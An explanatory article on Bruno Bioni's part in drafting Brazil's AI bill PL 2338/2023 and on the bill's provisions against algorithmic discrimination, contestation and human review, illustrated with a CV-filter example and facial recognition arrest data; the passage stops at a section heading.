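# Bruno Bioni on algorithmic discrimination and the anti-bias provisions of Brazil's AI bill

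## Who is Bruno Bioni, and how did discrimination become a subject of Brazil's AI bill?

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in data protection and the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, a school and research association. In 2022 he was one of eighteen legal experts on the jurists' commission, which the Brazilian Senate appointed to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Their draft became PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, "bill"), which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023. The bill covers algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified disadvantage to people or groups that comes from an automated system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). A special committee there held hearings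 in 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed, and began a round of seminars that October.

Bioni came to AI from privacy law. CPDP's *Bruno Bioni*, a profile for a privacy conference, lists a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo, and two books, on the function and limits of consent in data protection and on the principle of accountability. He also sits on the National Data Protection Council, which advises Brazil's data protection authority. In response to a question from MIT Sloan Management Review, Bioni disagreed that organisations were doing enough to manage AI risks. He argued that risk management is a collective effort that depends on public scrutiny, and that building society's ability to manage these risks democratically matters most. Otherwise, he warned, the technology may lead to technocracy. He showed the same interest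 in who takes part in oversight when he spoke inside the commission.

### The bill that came from the Chamber

The Senate already had an AI bill before it. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck had presented PL 21/2020 in February 2020. Silva and Garrote, in *Insufficiency of Ethical Principles for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recount how the Chamber put it on an urgent track in July 2021 and passed it that September, in a version by its rapporteur, Luiza Canziani, with little room for public debate. (Both worked as researchers at Data Privacy Brasil. Bioni did not sign the article.)

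In PL 21/2020, non-discrimination appeared only as a foundation and a principle. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues examined two clauses of the bill's Article 5 in *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the commission from the research institute IRIS. One clause called for mitigating the possibility that someone uses AI for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes. The other suggested that developers and operators of AI systems "seek to identify and mitigate biases" contrary to existing law. Neither clause set a consequence for doing nothing, and a firm could plausibly claim that trying was enough to satisfy the second. A rejected loan applicant could have cited the bill's non-discrimination principle but would have had no new procedure to use. The bill also lacked any right to have an automated decision reviewed, although the LGPD, Brazil's general data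 protection law of 2018, already gave people that right when a decision was fully automated.

Silva and Garrote argued that PL 21/2020 repeated an approach that had already failed. It would write ethical principles into law with no list of rights and duties and a good deal of self-regulation. By 2020, public and private bodies around the world had issued at least 173 sets of such principles for AI, yet documented cases of algorithmic racism and wrongful facial identification kept appearing.

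### The commission and the letter against it

Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the jurists' commission on 17 February 2022. Its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, recalled in Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022) that its task was to support the drafting of a substitute for PL 21/2020 and two other bills. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was the rapporteur, who steers the report and the text.

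Discrimination came up at the first meeting, on 30 March. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Senator Eduardo Gomes delivered a message from Pacheco asking how to combat the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition. Mendes then gave the examples of hiring systems that use biased historical data and people who lose their liberty because police software has misidentified them. She also cited the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the idea that good regulation could lead to systems designed to detect discrimination. So neither Bioni nor any other single member introduced the concern.

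The members did not all start from the same position. Ana Frazão, another of the jurists, told the meeting that they probably agreed on principles and aims but disagreed on how best to reach them. Fabrício da Mota Alves assured Bismarck, who was in the room, that his proposal would find supporters on the commission.

By then, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 digital rights and academic organisations, had already publicly criticised the commission's membership in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an open letter dated 23 February 2022, six days after the commission was created. The coalition welcomed the initiative but said the commission was "marked by the absence of black or indigenous jurists" and took no account of regional representation or of the interests that AI affects. It argued that AI can strengthen existing discrimination or create new forms of it, that an adequate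 law has to address the particular situation of the groups most affected, and that representatives of those groups must therefore help design it. The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint new members, and asked the jurists to set up thematic groups and hold hearings with gender and racial parity among the speakers.

One of the signatories was Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa, the research association that Bioni directs, so his organisation was objecting to the make-up of a commission he had just joined. The letter contains no statement by Bioni, though, and the association's signature is not good evidence of his personal view.

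The commission responded through its hearings, scheduled as twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022, according to the official programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*. Silva and Garrote found greater racial and gender representation among the invited speakers and took this as a sign that the commission was moving towards the antiracist struggle. They still called the step incipient, because a place on a panel does not carry the power of a seat on the commission. Members could question every speaker, work on the text and vote on it, while speakers had up to fifteen minutes and perhaps a short reply.

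Silva and Garrote's verdict was fairly warm, but they belonged to Bioni's organisation and so were friendly readers. Two years later, Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) took a more critical position but came to much the same conclusion, that the wider list of speakers had partly solved the problem.

### What the antiracist experts asked for

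The panel on bias and discrimination met on the morning of 12 May 2022, and Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) record it almost word for word. Tarcízio Silva, a researcher who wrote the book *Racismo algorítmico* ("Algorithmic Racism"), reported a survey that asked 113 Black technology specialists from across Brazil about the problems and possibilities of digital technology for the Black population. They put epistemic racism first, by which he meant that institutions do not hear or do not consider the contributions of Black scholars, activists, managers and developers. He told the commission that its own composition represented that exclusion rather well. He also said that a "double opacity" makes algorithmic racism very hard to discuss, because Brazilians deny racism and the technology's defenders deny that it has social effects.

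He asked for a law with enforcement mechanisms, not only principles, an explicit commitment to antiracism in the text, and a debate on banning some technologies, above all facial recognition in public spaces. As an alternative to a ban, he proposed a "reactive moratorium", so called because the harms had already happened and researchers had documented them.

Silvio Almeida, a legal scholar who had written on structural racism, told the jurists to keep indirect discrimination in view when they wrote their rules. He used the term for disadvantage that a neutral-looking criterion causes without a legitimate justification. He described a 1970s case in which the United States Supreme Court ruled on an electricity company that used intelligence tests to decide promotions. Black employees had grown up under school segregation, so the tests in effect measured access to schools that only white children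 could attend. Almeida also wanted people who create AI systems to have a positive duty to demonstrate steps against discrimination, in addition to refraining from it.

The other two speakers described other kinds of harm. Denise Carvalho, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, presented a study of three online image banks. A search for "family" brought up white families, and in the results Black women appeared alone more often than white women did. This harm is hard to address through a law that relies on complaints about decisions, because nobody has lost a job or a loan. Jamila Venturini, of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales, discussed the emergency aid that Brazil paid during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal, and the disputes overloaded the courts.

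That afternoon the commission held a separate panel on transparency, explainability, review, the right to human intervention and the correction of bias. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists four speakers. One was Bianca Kremer, a legal scholar who has argued, as Silva and Garrote report, that AI governance in the Global South must treat race as a central organising element or settle for empty ethical principles. More than six months before they approved a draft bill, the jurists had already grouped the correction of bias with human review, in which a person re-examines an automated decision and has the power to change it.

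In a written submission on 30 June, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) went further, asking the commission to make antiracism a legal criterion of validity for funding, developing and using AI in Brazil. A system that failed the test would be unlawful, whereas PL 21/2020 would have treated it only as undesirable. The coalition admitted that an abstract norm has little immediate effect on programmers' daily work, so it paired the criterion with impact reports that would identify likely harms in advance. It also asked for a right to human review and for bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public spaces.

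The coalition defined antiracist technology as technology that actively opposes racial inequality produced by claiming a causal link between people's physical or genetic features and their intellect, culture, behaviour or personality. This definition fits software that claims to read character from a face, but it fits Almeida's promotion tests badly, because the electricity company needed no theory about race for its tests to exclude Black workers.

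IRIS similarly asked for principles that specifically address antiracism. It also wanted a right to review even when a decision is not fully automated, because a person is usually involved in Brazilian government decisions and a literal reading of the LGPD's condition would make the right almost useless.

### From report to bill

The commission had 120 days from its first meeting and needed an extension. According to IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, the commission received 102 written contributions and asked the Senate's legislative consultants to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. The jurists approved their report on 1 December 2022 and delivered it five days later. The report runs from page 4 to page 915 of the Senate's gazette, according to the record of proceedings in Senado Federal (2022).

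Only about 20 pages of that served as the basis for the bill, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Para filtrar as faces da IA*. A draft by jurists has no standing in Congress until a legislator adopts it, and for some months none did. On 14 April 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) published another open letter, asking for someone to formally propose the text in the Senate so that members of Congress could debate it. The coalition had objected to the commission's composition but now defended its draft, and Data Privacy Brasil's research association signed again. Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 the following month.

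The antiracist experts got part of what they had asked for. The original text contained definitions of discrimination, rights for affected persons (people about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision) and duties for those who supply and use the systems. It did not include the ban on facial recognition, and Ação Educativa records criticism of the commission for that omission.

### Bioni's own part

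The commission wrote the anti-discrimination articles collectively, so they can't be attributed to Bioni personally. According to the Senado Federal minutes, his opening speech on 30 March praised a work plan that gave most of its phases to listening to society. He asked for lessons from the Global South as well as the North, and spoke of getting the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks. He did not mention discrimination or race. He and Thiago Sombra were due to moderate an April panel on experience in different sectors, including public security. Danilo Doneda moderated the panel on bias, and Claudia Lima Marques and Clara Iglesias Keller moderated the one on review.

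Bioni's clearest intervention on discrimination came at the end of the bias panel, when he asked the speakers two questions. He asked Tarcízio Silva how the drafting of the law could address the way knowledge reproduces racism, and whether it would help to include a chapter on the role of public authorities, like the one in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. He asked Almeida whether a multisector council like the LGPD's would be enough to secure democratic control. Both questions concern institutions and legislative technique, and neither proposes a definition of discrimination. The Senado Federal transcript contains no answer to either. The sound failed, Doneda closed the panel, and Cueva asked the speakers to send written replies.

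Bioni was more direct in 2023, after the commission had finished. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that AI programs that learn from databases of the past and present can often reproduce or amplify patterns of discrimination. In the same interview, he rejected any "silver bullet" that would impose the same governance on every sector, and defended the bill's approach of sorting systems by risk level.

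## What counts as discrimination under the bill, and why was it tied to racial inequality?

In *Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, Senator Pacheco (2023) put the jurists' main rules on discrimination in Article 4, which defines the terms, and Article 12, which contains the ban.

Item VI of Article 4 defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose "purpose or effect" is to nullify or restrict a person's equal enjoyment of a right because of a personal characteristic. The characteristics include race, colour or ethnicity, geographical origin, gender, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, age, disability, religion and political opinions, and the words "such as" leave the list open. The phrase "purpose or effect" matters most because it covers discrimination that nobody intended. A bank that sets up a credit model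 to reject Black customers has a discriminatory purpose, but if the model rejects them because of patterns in old loan files, the effect is enough, and a rejected customer doesn't have to prove intent.

Item VII covers indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule, practice or criterion disadvantages members of a specific group or "has the capacity" to do so. There is an exception if the rule, practice or criterion has a reasonable and legitimate aim or reason, judged against equality and other fundamental rights. The "capacity" threshold is low enough that, on a plain reading, someone could challenge a hiring rule before it had excluded anyone, by showing how it would work.

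Article 4 does not separately define direct discrimination, although Articles 5 and 12 both use the term. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) treat item VI as that definition in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*, a position paper for Data Privacy Brasil's research association. But item VI also covers unintended effects, so it overlaps with item VII, and only item VII provides for a justification.

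Article 12 gives affected persons a right to fair and equal treatment and prohibits the implementation and use of AI systems that "may lead to" direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. Under the article, this can happen when a system uses sensitive personal data or has disproportionate impacts because of characteristics like race, or when it disadvantages a specific group or worsens its vulnerability, "even if apparently neutral criteria are used". Read literally, "may lead to" would cover almost any system that sorts people, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on the exception in the article's final paragraph. The exception allows differentiation between individuals or groups for "demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate objectives or justifications", in light of equality and other fundamental rights.

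Bioni and colleagues give racial quotas as an example of what the exception protects. Reserving university places for Black students is both a distinction and a preference based on race, and item VI names both. But the exception applies to direct as well as indirect discrimination, so a company could also use it to try to justify openly using race, age or disability. The word "demonstrated" at least suggests that the company would need evidence.

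### The treaty behind the definitions

Bioni and colleagues trace both definitions to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2013. This origin is central to their argument that the bill does not uncritically copy foreign models. They write that Brazil needs some rules of its own because it has deep inequalities of race, gender, class and territory, while most AI systems carry male, Western, white and wealthy patterns. They argue that the bill recognises the country's structural inequalities by adopting the Convention's definitions.

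Structural racism is racial inequality that institutions and markets produce in their ordinary operation, even when no one intends it. A law that covered only deliberate exclusion would miss most of it. Item VII covers it because a claimant can base a claim on a neutral rule and its result.

The three authors point to other parts of the bill that serve the same purpose. An algorithmic impact assessment, the documented study of a system's risks, must record possible discriminatory effects. The future regulator can add a system to the high-risk list because it affects a vulnerable group. Public bodies have extra duties, partly because poorer Brazilians depend more on the state. By contrast, they found that three other AI bills before Congress did not mention non-discrimination.

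They also criticised the bill as "defensive", because it protects people from bad results but does little to encourage diverse Brazilian datasets, ethical systems or public education. They suggested a chapter on the duties of public authorities, modelled on the Marco Civil da Internet. Bioni had asked Tarcízio Silva about such a chapter at the May 2022 hearing, and the paper draws on Silva's later writing to argue for one.

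The idea of tying AI law to this commitment predates the paper, which cites the final report of the jurists' commission for the point about the Convention. Silva and Silva (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil*, record that civil society groups had already criticised legislators for overlooking constitutional commitments to combat direct and indirect discrimination, citing a 2022 submission from Juristas Negras ("Black women jurists") on PL 21/2020.

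The original text follows the Convention closely, with a few changes. Both use the phrase "purpose or effect", and both cover neutral criteria that can cause disadvantage. The Convention covers race, colour, lineage and national or ethnic origin, and the bill extends the same approach to gender, class, age and other grounds. For indirect discrimination, the Convention requires a "particular disadvantage" and tests any justification against international human rights law. The bill drops "particular" and refers to equality and fundamental rights instead of international human rights law. The Convention also protects affirmative action in a separate clause, provided the measures end once they achieve their aim. The bill covers quotas under its general exception, which doesn't include that condition.

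Under Brazil's Constitution, a human rights treaty has the force of a constitutional amendment if each house of Congress approves it in two rounds by three-fifths of its members. The Convention met that condition, and Bioni and colleagues date its constitutional status from 2022. Courts can therefore already set aside an ordinary law that conflicts with it. Even if Congress deleted item VII, a Black job applicant could still invoke the Convention's definition of indirect racial discrimination. The bill's wording matters more for people who complain of indirect discrimination by age or class, because they could not invoke that definition.

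Even if the bill copies the Convention, it would not share the treaty's rank. It would be an ordinary law that a later Congress could amend. The Convention commits its members to pass laws that define and prohibit racial discrimination, in private business as well as government, but it has no procedures for AI. For example, it does not require an employer to test a CV filter or explain a rejection. The bill's practical benefit would come from imposing duties like these, and from letting people contest decisions and have a human review them, so that they can use the ban on discrimination.

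The argument that the bill is not an uncritical import is stronger as a claim about how the jurists chose its provisions than about where those provisions came from. Indirect discrimination did not originate in Brazil. Silvio Almeida had explained it to the jurists through an American case, and the words "purpose or effect" were already in the 1965 United Nations convention on racial discrimination. The bill's risk levels resemble the European Union's. Bioni and colleagues accept this and welcome foreign provisions that make sense in Brazil. They are right on the narrower point that the jurists chose definitions Brazil had already accepted at constitutional level to address a problem Brazil has.

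### A CV filter that uses postcodes

At a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, Bioni used CV screening to explain why context matters. He said that a system that filters and assesses CVs affects a person's access to work, so it calls for more care than the same technology in a simple chatbot (Senado Federal, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, hearing transcript, 2023). He did not mention race in that example.

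Suppose a company receives applications from 500 Black candidates and 500 white candidates. Its filter scores them partly by postcode and has no information on race. It passes 100 Black candidates (20%) and 200 white candidates (40%), so a Black candidate is half as likely to pass. With groups this large, a gap of 20 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Postcodes can produce this result because they carry information about income, which in Brazil is closely related to race. In the collection Silva and Silva organised, Ana Bárbara Gomes Pereira cites census data showing that most Brazilians in socioeconomic vulnerability are Black. She also illustrates the inequality between districts in São Paulo, where wealthy Itaim Bibi has 49 mobile antennas per square kilometre and Marsilac has 0.02. A filter that favours addresses in places like Itaim Bibi can therefore disadvantage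 Black people even if it doesn't use data on race.

This may be indirect discrimination under item VII, because a neutral criterion appears to put a specific group at a disadvantage. The pass rates alone don't show that the postcode caused the gap, since the two groups might also differ in experience or another factor that the filter scores. The company could check by running the same 1,000 CVs through the filter without postcodes. If the Black pass rate rose from 20% to 35% and the white rate stayed at 40%, the postcode would account for 15 points of the 20-point gap.

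Neither Article 4 nor Article 12 sets a numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, American federal guidelines on hiring from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is 0.5, well below 0.8. Under the Brazilian text, a judge or regulator would have to decide how large a gap matters, which is fairly easy when the rates are 20% and 40% but much harder when they are 36% and 40%. Without a set number, people can challenge unfair rules that affect small groups, where percentages are unreliable, but employers are less sure of what they must fix.

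Under the exception, the company might argue that it prefers people who live nearby because they stay longer in the job. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, but the company would still have to demonstrate that postcodes predict how long staff stay and that the criterion is reasonable. The postcode would be hard to defend if the company could ask candidates whether they can manage the journey. An emergency repair service whose workers must reach a site within thirty minutes would have a better case, though even there travel time would fit the aim more closely. The original text does not expressly require a company to choose the less harmful alternative, so a court would have to read that requirement into "reasonable".

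If the company instead reserved some interviews for Black candidates to correct past exclusion, it would be using race openly. The exception could still protect the company, for the same reason it protects quotas. Hiring is on the bill's high-risk list, so the company would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment under either policy.

### What the facial recognition figures measure

The best-known Brazilian figure on AI and race comes from policing. At the October 2023 hearing, Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, told senators that, according to some surveys, 90% of people arrested through facial recognition were Black. She credited the count to Pablo Nunes, a political scientist at the research centre CESeC. She had also warned that AI must not worsen discrimination in a country with structural racism. Bioni, who spoke later, recalled her examples and listed unlawful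 arrests through facial recognition among the harms of AI, but he gave no figure and did not mention race.

Nunes's count appeared in 2019 in *Retratos da violência*, a report by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors violence and policing. He told Brasil de Fato that state governments had not answered requests for contracts and rules, so the network collected cases from the press and from police forces' own channels. It found 151 arrests in four states: 51.7% in Bahia, 37.1% in Rio de Janeiro, 7.3% in Santa Catarina and 3.3% in Paraíba. Drug dealing, mostly small-scale, and petty robbery made up nearly half the cases.

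The 90% refers to only some of the 151 people. The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* reports that the network had information on race, or a photograph, in 42 cases, and that 90.5% of those people were Black. The arithmetic supports this, since 38 out of 42 is 90.5% and no whole number out of 151 gives that percentage. Later accounts omitted this detail. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The challenges of regulating artificial intelligence* (2024) applied the 90% to all 151 people, citing Magno and Bezerra's *Black surveillance* (2020), which includes Nunes's chapter in its references.

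The count did not record the race of the other 109 people. If none of them was Black, the share would fall to 25%, and if all of them were, it would rise to 97%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 42 people whose race was recorded are not a random sample, because they depend on which cases the press or police chose to describe or photograph. Ramos, Nunes and Paiva (2019), in *Letalidade da polícia do Rio é 10 vezes maior*, acknowledged that the network's wider monitoring captured only part of what happened. In five months it had found only 14 cases with an explicit complaint of racism or racial insult, and the three coordinators took this as a sign of how much silence there is about race in reports of violence.

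Even a complete count would need something to compare it with, because more than half of the arrests were in Bahia, where about four in five residents are Black or brown, the two census groups that Brazilian researchers usually combine as Black. The 2019 figure comes without the comparisons that would help, such as the racial make-up of people with outstanding warrants, of people who walked past the cameras, and of people whom police arrested for similar crimes by ordinary means. It also counts arrests, not mistakes, although The Rio Times describes the people as arrested "without reason".

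CESeC later raised its 2019 total. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives 184 arrests for that year, over 90% of them of Black people, and 509 for 2019 to 2022. Nunes said the real number was much higher. The technology had spread much further by 2025, when *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, a survey by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU), counted 337 active projects with about 81 million Brazilians potentially under surveillance. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that CESeC separately identified 24 cases of system failure between 2019 and April 2025. Because these are only the known cases, they show that errors happen but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

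### Biased errors and unequal use

A facial recognition system can harm Black people by misidentifying them more often than white people. Even if it identifies everyone correctly, it can still harm them if police use it mainly against people who are already more likely to be arrested.

Evidence for the first comes largely from abroad. The Rio Times describes *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems on 1,270 faces from African and Nordic countries. The least accurate system correctly identified the gender of 99.7% of lighter-skinned men and 65.3% of darker-skinned women. Identifying gender is a different task from matching a face to a wanted list, and the systems tested are now old. The study is a good reason to test Brazilian systems by race, but it doesn't measure how often those systems are wrong.

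Police figures from the Brazilian state of Bahia don't show whether false alerts fell more heavily on Black people. The state's security secretariat, SSP-BA (2019), reported 152 positive alerts during Carnival that year, 32 people stopped and taken in, and one arrest, on a murder warrant. These totals suggest that many alerts produced no result, but some of those may have been correct matches that officers didn't reach in time.

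Nunes explains his count mostly by unequal use of the technology. He told Brasil de Fato that it speeds up a criminal justice system that has long punished Black people more than white people, and he drew attention to the minor drug cases. In Rio the cameras were in Copacabana and around the Maracanã stadium, and in Salvador they were at metro stations and bus terminals, so they weren't necessarily in poor areas. The wanted list may matter more than the location. Bahia's system draws on the national database of arrest warrants. If 80% of the people on such a list were Black and the cameras found everyone on it equally often, 80% of the arrests would be of Black people even with no false matches.

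Bioni told Pesquisa FAPESP that training on past data can reproduce or amplify discrimination. This applies most directly to software like the CV filter. Suppose managers used to hire 25% of applicants from a poor district and 35% from a rich one. A filter that learns those rates and passes only people with a predicted chance above 30% will reject everyone from the poor district, widening the original ten-point gap. Bioni was speaking generally about how such systems learn, and the 90% figure printed near his remark is the magazine's own.

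Better training data might correct a filter like that, or a face-matching system that makes more mistakes with darker skin, but it wouldn't change a wanted list full of minor drug offences. Article 12 could apply in either case, because it covers the use of a system and its disproportionate impacts, whether or not the system is accurate. Police would answer that carrying out a judge's warrant is a legitimate objective. That argument would be strong for the murder warrant at Carnival but weaker for cameras that mostly catch small-time dealers. Courts would not have had to weigh it under the ban on facial recognition in policing that campaigners wanted.

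## Why does Bioni say a ban on discrimination needs contestation and human review?

Article 12 would forbid companies from using a discriminatory CV filter, but a rejected applicant may not know that the filter exists. At the Senate hearing of 17 October 2023, Bioni argued that a principle of non-discrimination is useless without rights and procedures to put it into practice.

Bioni was responding to people who wanted a law of principles, like PL 21/2020. Juliano Maranhão, another former member of the jurists' commission, told the same hearing that some defenders of PL 21/2020 thought PL 2338/2023 was too detailed and feared that its governance rules would hold back investment.

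In the Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Bioni began by saying there was broad agreement in the European Union, UNESCO and OECD debates that regulation was necessary and had to set out at least minimal procedures for rights and duties. He then argued that a law with procedures is no less a law of principles. In his view, including some procedure is a way of taking principles seriously, because otherwise nobody could put them into practice. For example, he said that stating non-discrimination as a principle would achieve nothing unless the law also established workable rights, such as explanation and transparency, or required algorithmic impact assessments.

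Bioni's examples do not include contestation or human review, which Laura Schertel Mendes had listed earlier in the hearing. His argument extends to both because he referred to the rights "as this bill proposes", but the explicit link between contestation and discrimination comes from the justification that Senator Pacheco attached to the bill.

The argument is a good criticism of PL 21/2020, which included the principle of non-discrimination but not the procedures for contestation and human review. It goes too far if it means that a ban alone achieves nothing, since a court can apply a ban directly. But to bring a case, a claimant needs facts that the company holds.

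In a study of bank loans, Cristina Godoy, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, looked at 2,300 court cases in the state of São Paulo. She told Pesquisa FAPESP that 90% of the claimants did not recognise loans that banks had approved through facial biometrics. The court usually sided with the banks because it considered facial biometrics a secure substitute for a signature. Godoy said customers find it hard to contest the banks' position when they don't know who supplied the system, how it was developed or what counts as a match. These were contract disputes, and the figures don't cover race, but someone who suspects discrimination would face the same lack of information.

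Bioni's argument doesn't settle how much procedure is enough. He asked for "a minimum", and a critic could accept that and still think the bill contains too much.

### The review right that Brazil already has

Article 20 of the LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. In 2019 Congress passed a paragraph requiring a human to carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it on 8 July.

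He gave economic reasons in the veto message, *Mensagem Nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019*. He argued that human review of any fully automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. It would also affect credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit to consumers, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy.

The vetoed paragraph was more flexible than this suggests. It left the details to the data protection authority, which would have had to consider an organisation's nature and size or the volume of data it processed. The authority could perhaps have asked less of a small startup than of a large bank.

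According to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, a civil society coalition that included Intervozes asked legislators to reverse at least three of the nine vetoes to the law and raised the right to review of automated decisions. Congress upheld the veto on human review on 2 October 2019. This meant that another machine could do the review, according to Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019). That may be little help to someone who suspects bias, because a second program trained on the same records could easily repeat the first one's result.

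The original text of the AI bill would bring back human review. It would also drop the LGPD's condition that the decision be fully automated, a condition IRIS had warned the commission about.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose Joana, who is Black, applies for a job, and the CV filter from the earlier example rejects her partly because of her postcode. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) sets out her rights in Articles 5 to 11. Article 5 lists them and requires suppliers and operators of AI systems to explain clearly how to exercise them. Under Article 6, people can defend these rights before administrative bodies or in court, individually or collectively.

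Joana's first right, under Article 7, is to information, whatever the system's level of risk. The company would have to tell her that it uses an automated system, what the system does and what part humans play in the decision. It would also have to describe the categories of personal data involved and its measures against discrimination. People must receive this information before "contracting or using" the system, which fits a customer better than a job applicant, because here the employer contracts and uses it. But the right belongs to affected persons, so the sensible reading is that Joana should have the information before the filter scores her CV.

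After the rejection, she can ask for an explanation under Article 8. It must cover the main factors in her case, the data and its source, how much the system contributed to the decision, and how she can contest it. The explanation must be free and in language she can understand. The company has fifteen days to provide it, or thirty if the case is complex. Article 8 has no threshold of seriousness and no exception for trade secrets. But Article 20 protects trade secrets when companies give people information to interpret the results of high-risk systems, and an employer would probably cite it to avoid disclosing the exact weight of each factor.

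If the company replies that her postcode lowered her score, Joana can then contest the result under Article 9, which applies to decisions, recommendations and predictions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect a person's interests. Losing a chance of a job should meet that test. She can have wrong data corrected, such as an old address. If the address is right, she can still challenge what the filter inferred from it. Article 9 covers discriminatory or unreasonable inferences, including those that rely on unsuitable data or unreliable statistical methods, or that don't take proper account of someone's individual characteristics. Joana could argue on this last ground that her score was based on her neighbours' characteristics instead of her own.

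Article 10 lets her ask for human review, with much the same threshold. The company can refuse only if it proves that human review is impossible, a far stricter test than showing that it would be expensive or inconvenient. Even then, it must have the decision re-examined by other effective means, consider her arguments and repair any damage. Article 10 doesn't expressly require that the reviewer be able to change the result. For high-risk systems like this one, Article 20 mostly fills this gap by requiring that the people who oversee them be able to disregard or reverse the output.

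Article 11 requires human involvement even if nobody requests it. If a decision has effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety, people must be significantly involved and a human must make the final decision. One job rejection probably wouldn't meet this test, but an arrest is much more likely to. Article 15 separately requires that any law allowing live facial recognition make an officer review a match before acting on it.

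Contestation and human review may come too late to help Joana, because the original text gives companies a deadline for explanations but not for either of these. She could petition the future regulator, but only after the company had failed to resolve her complaint within a period that further rules would set, and by then someone else might have the job.

### What Joana cannot see

Even a full explanation would cover only Joana's own case. She would learn that her postcode counted against her, but not that the filter passed white candidates at twice the rate of Black candidates, which would be her best evidence of indirect discrimination.

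Individual complaints would also leave most of the harm in place. In the earlier example, the postcode filter kept out 75 Black candidates. Suppose 15 of them contest the decision and a perfect reviewer accepts all 15. The Black pass rate rises only from 20% to 23%. Correcting the filter would help all 75, including the 60 who did not complain.

The bill's main way of finding such a problem is the algorithmic impact assessment, which Article 22 requires for high-risk systems. Article 24 divides it into preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. Assessors must record how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it could affect, and the results of tests for effects on rights, with special attention to discrimination. An employer that compared pass rates by race could find the gap before Joana applied. If a company discovers an unexpected risk later, it must immediately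 inform the regulator and the people affected.

Joana might still not see the figures. Article 26 makes the assessment's conclusions public, subject to trade secrets, but the minimum content covers only the system's purpose and context, the measures against risk, the risk that remains, and any participation by affected groups. It doesn't include test results. The regulator receives the assessment, so it would be better able than Joana to act on the gap. If an organisation could obtain the figures, it could also use them in a collective claim under Article 6.

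Members of the commission disagreed about what the assessment was for. Thiago Sombra told the October hearing that it was a company's own judgement about the products it puts on the market, and he welcomed the room this left for private initiative. Bioni and colleagues wanted more outside scrutiny. They argued that an assessment is an effective accountability tool when the public can read at least one version of it, the communities at risk take part, and it covers social as well as individual rights. They criticised the bill on the last point because it did not expressly include collective rights, such as those concerning work and the environment.

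Bioni and colleagues have the better case on discrimination. A company that alone judges its own filter has little incentive to look for a gap it would then have to fix. Article 23 partly meets their position by requiring assessors to be functionally independent, and the regulator can decide when they must come from outside the company.

Article 21 adds duties for public bodies that use high-risk systems. Before using one, they must hold a public consultation and hearings, and provide information about the data, the system's logic and its test results. They must use data that represents the affected population and test that data for discriminatory bias. Citizens have a right to a human explanation and to human review by a competent official, and Article 10's exception for impossibility does not apply. If a public body can't eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the assessment,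 it must stop using the system. These rules could have made a real difference to the pandemic emergency aid that Jamila Venturini described to the commission.

But one rule in the same article could make racial bias harder to detect. Public bodies may not process data on race, colour or ethnicity in biometric systems unless a law expressly allows it. The rule presumably exists to prevent racial profiling, but a police force could cite it to avoid checking whether its cameras misidentify Black people more often than other people, even though Article 21 requires tests for bias. Congress could solve this with an express exception for audits.

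### Would these duties hold back Brazilian companies?

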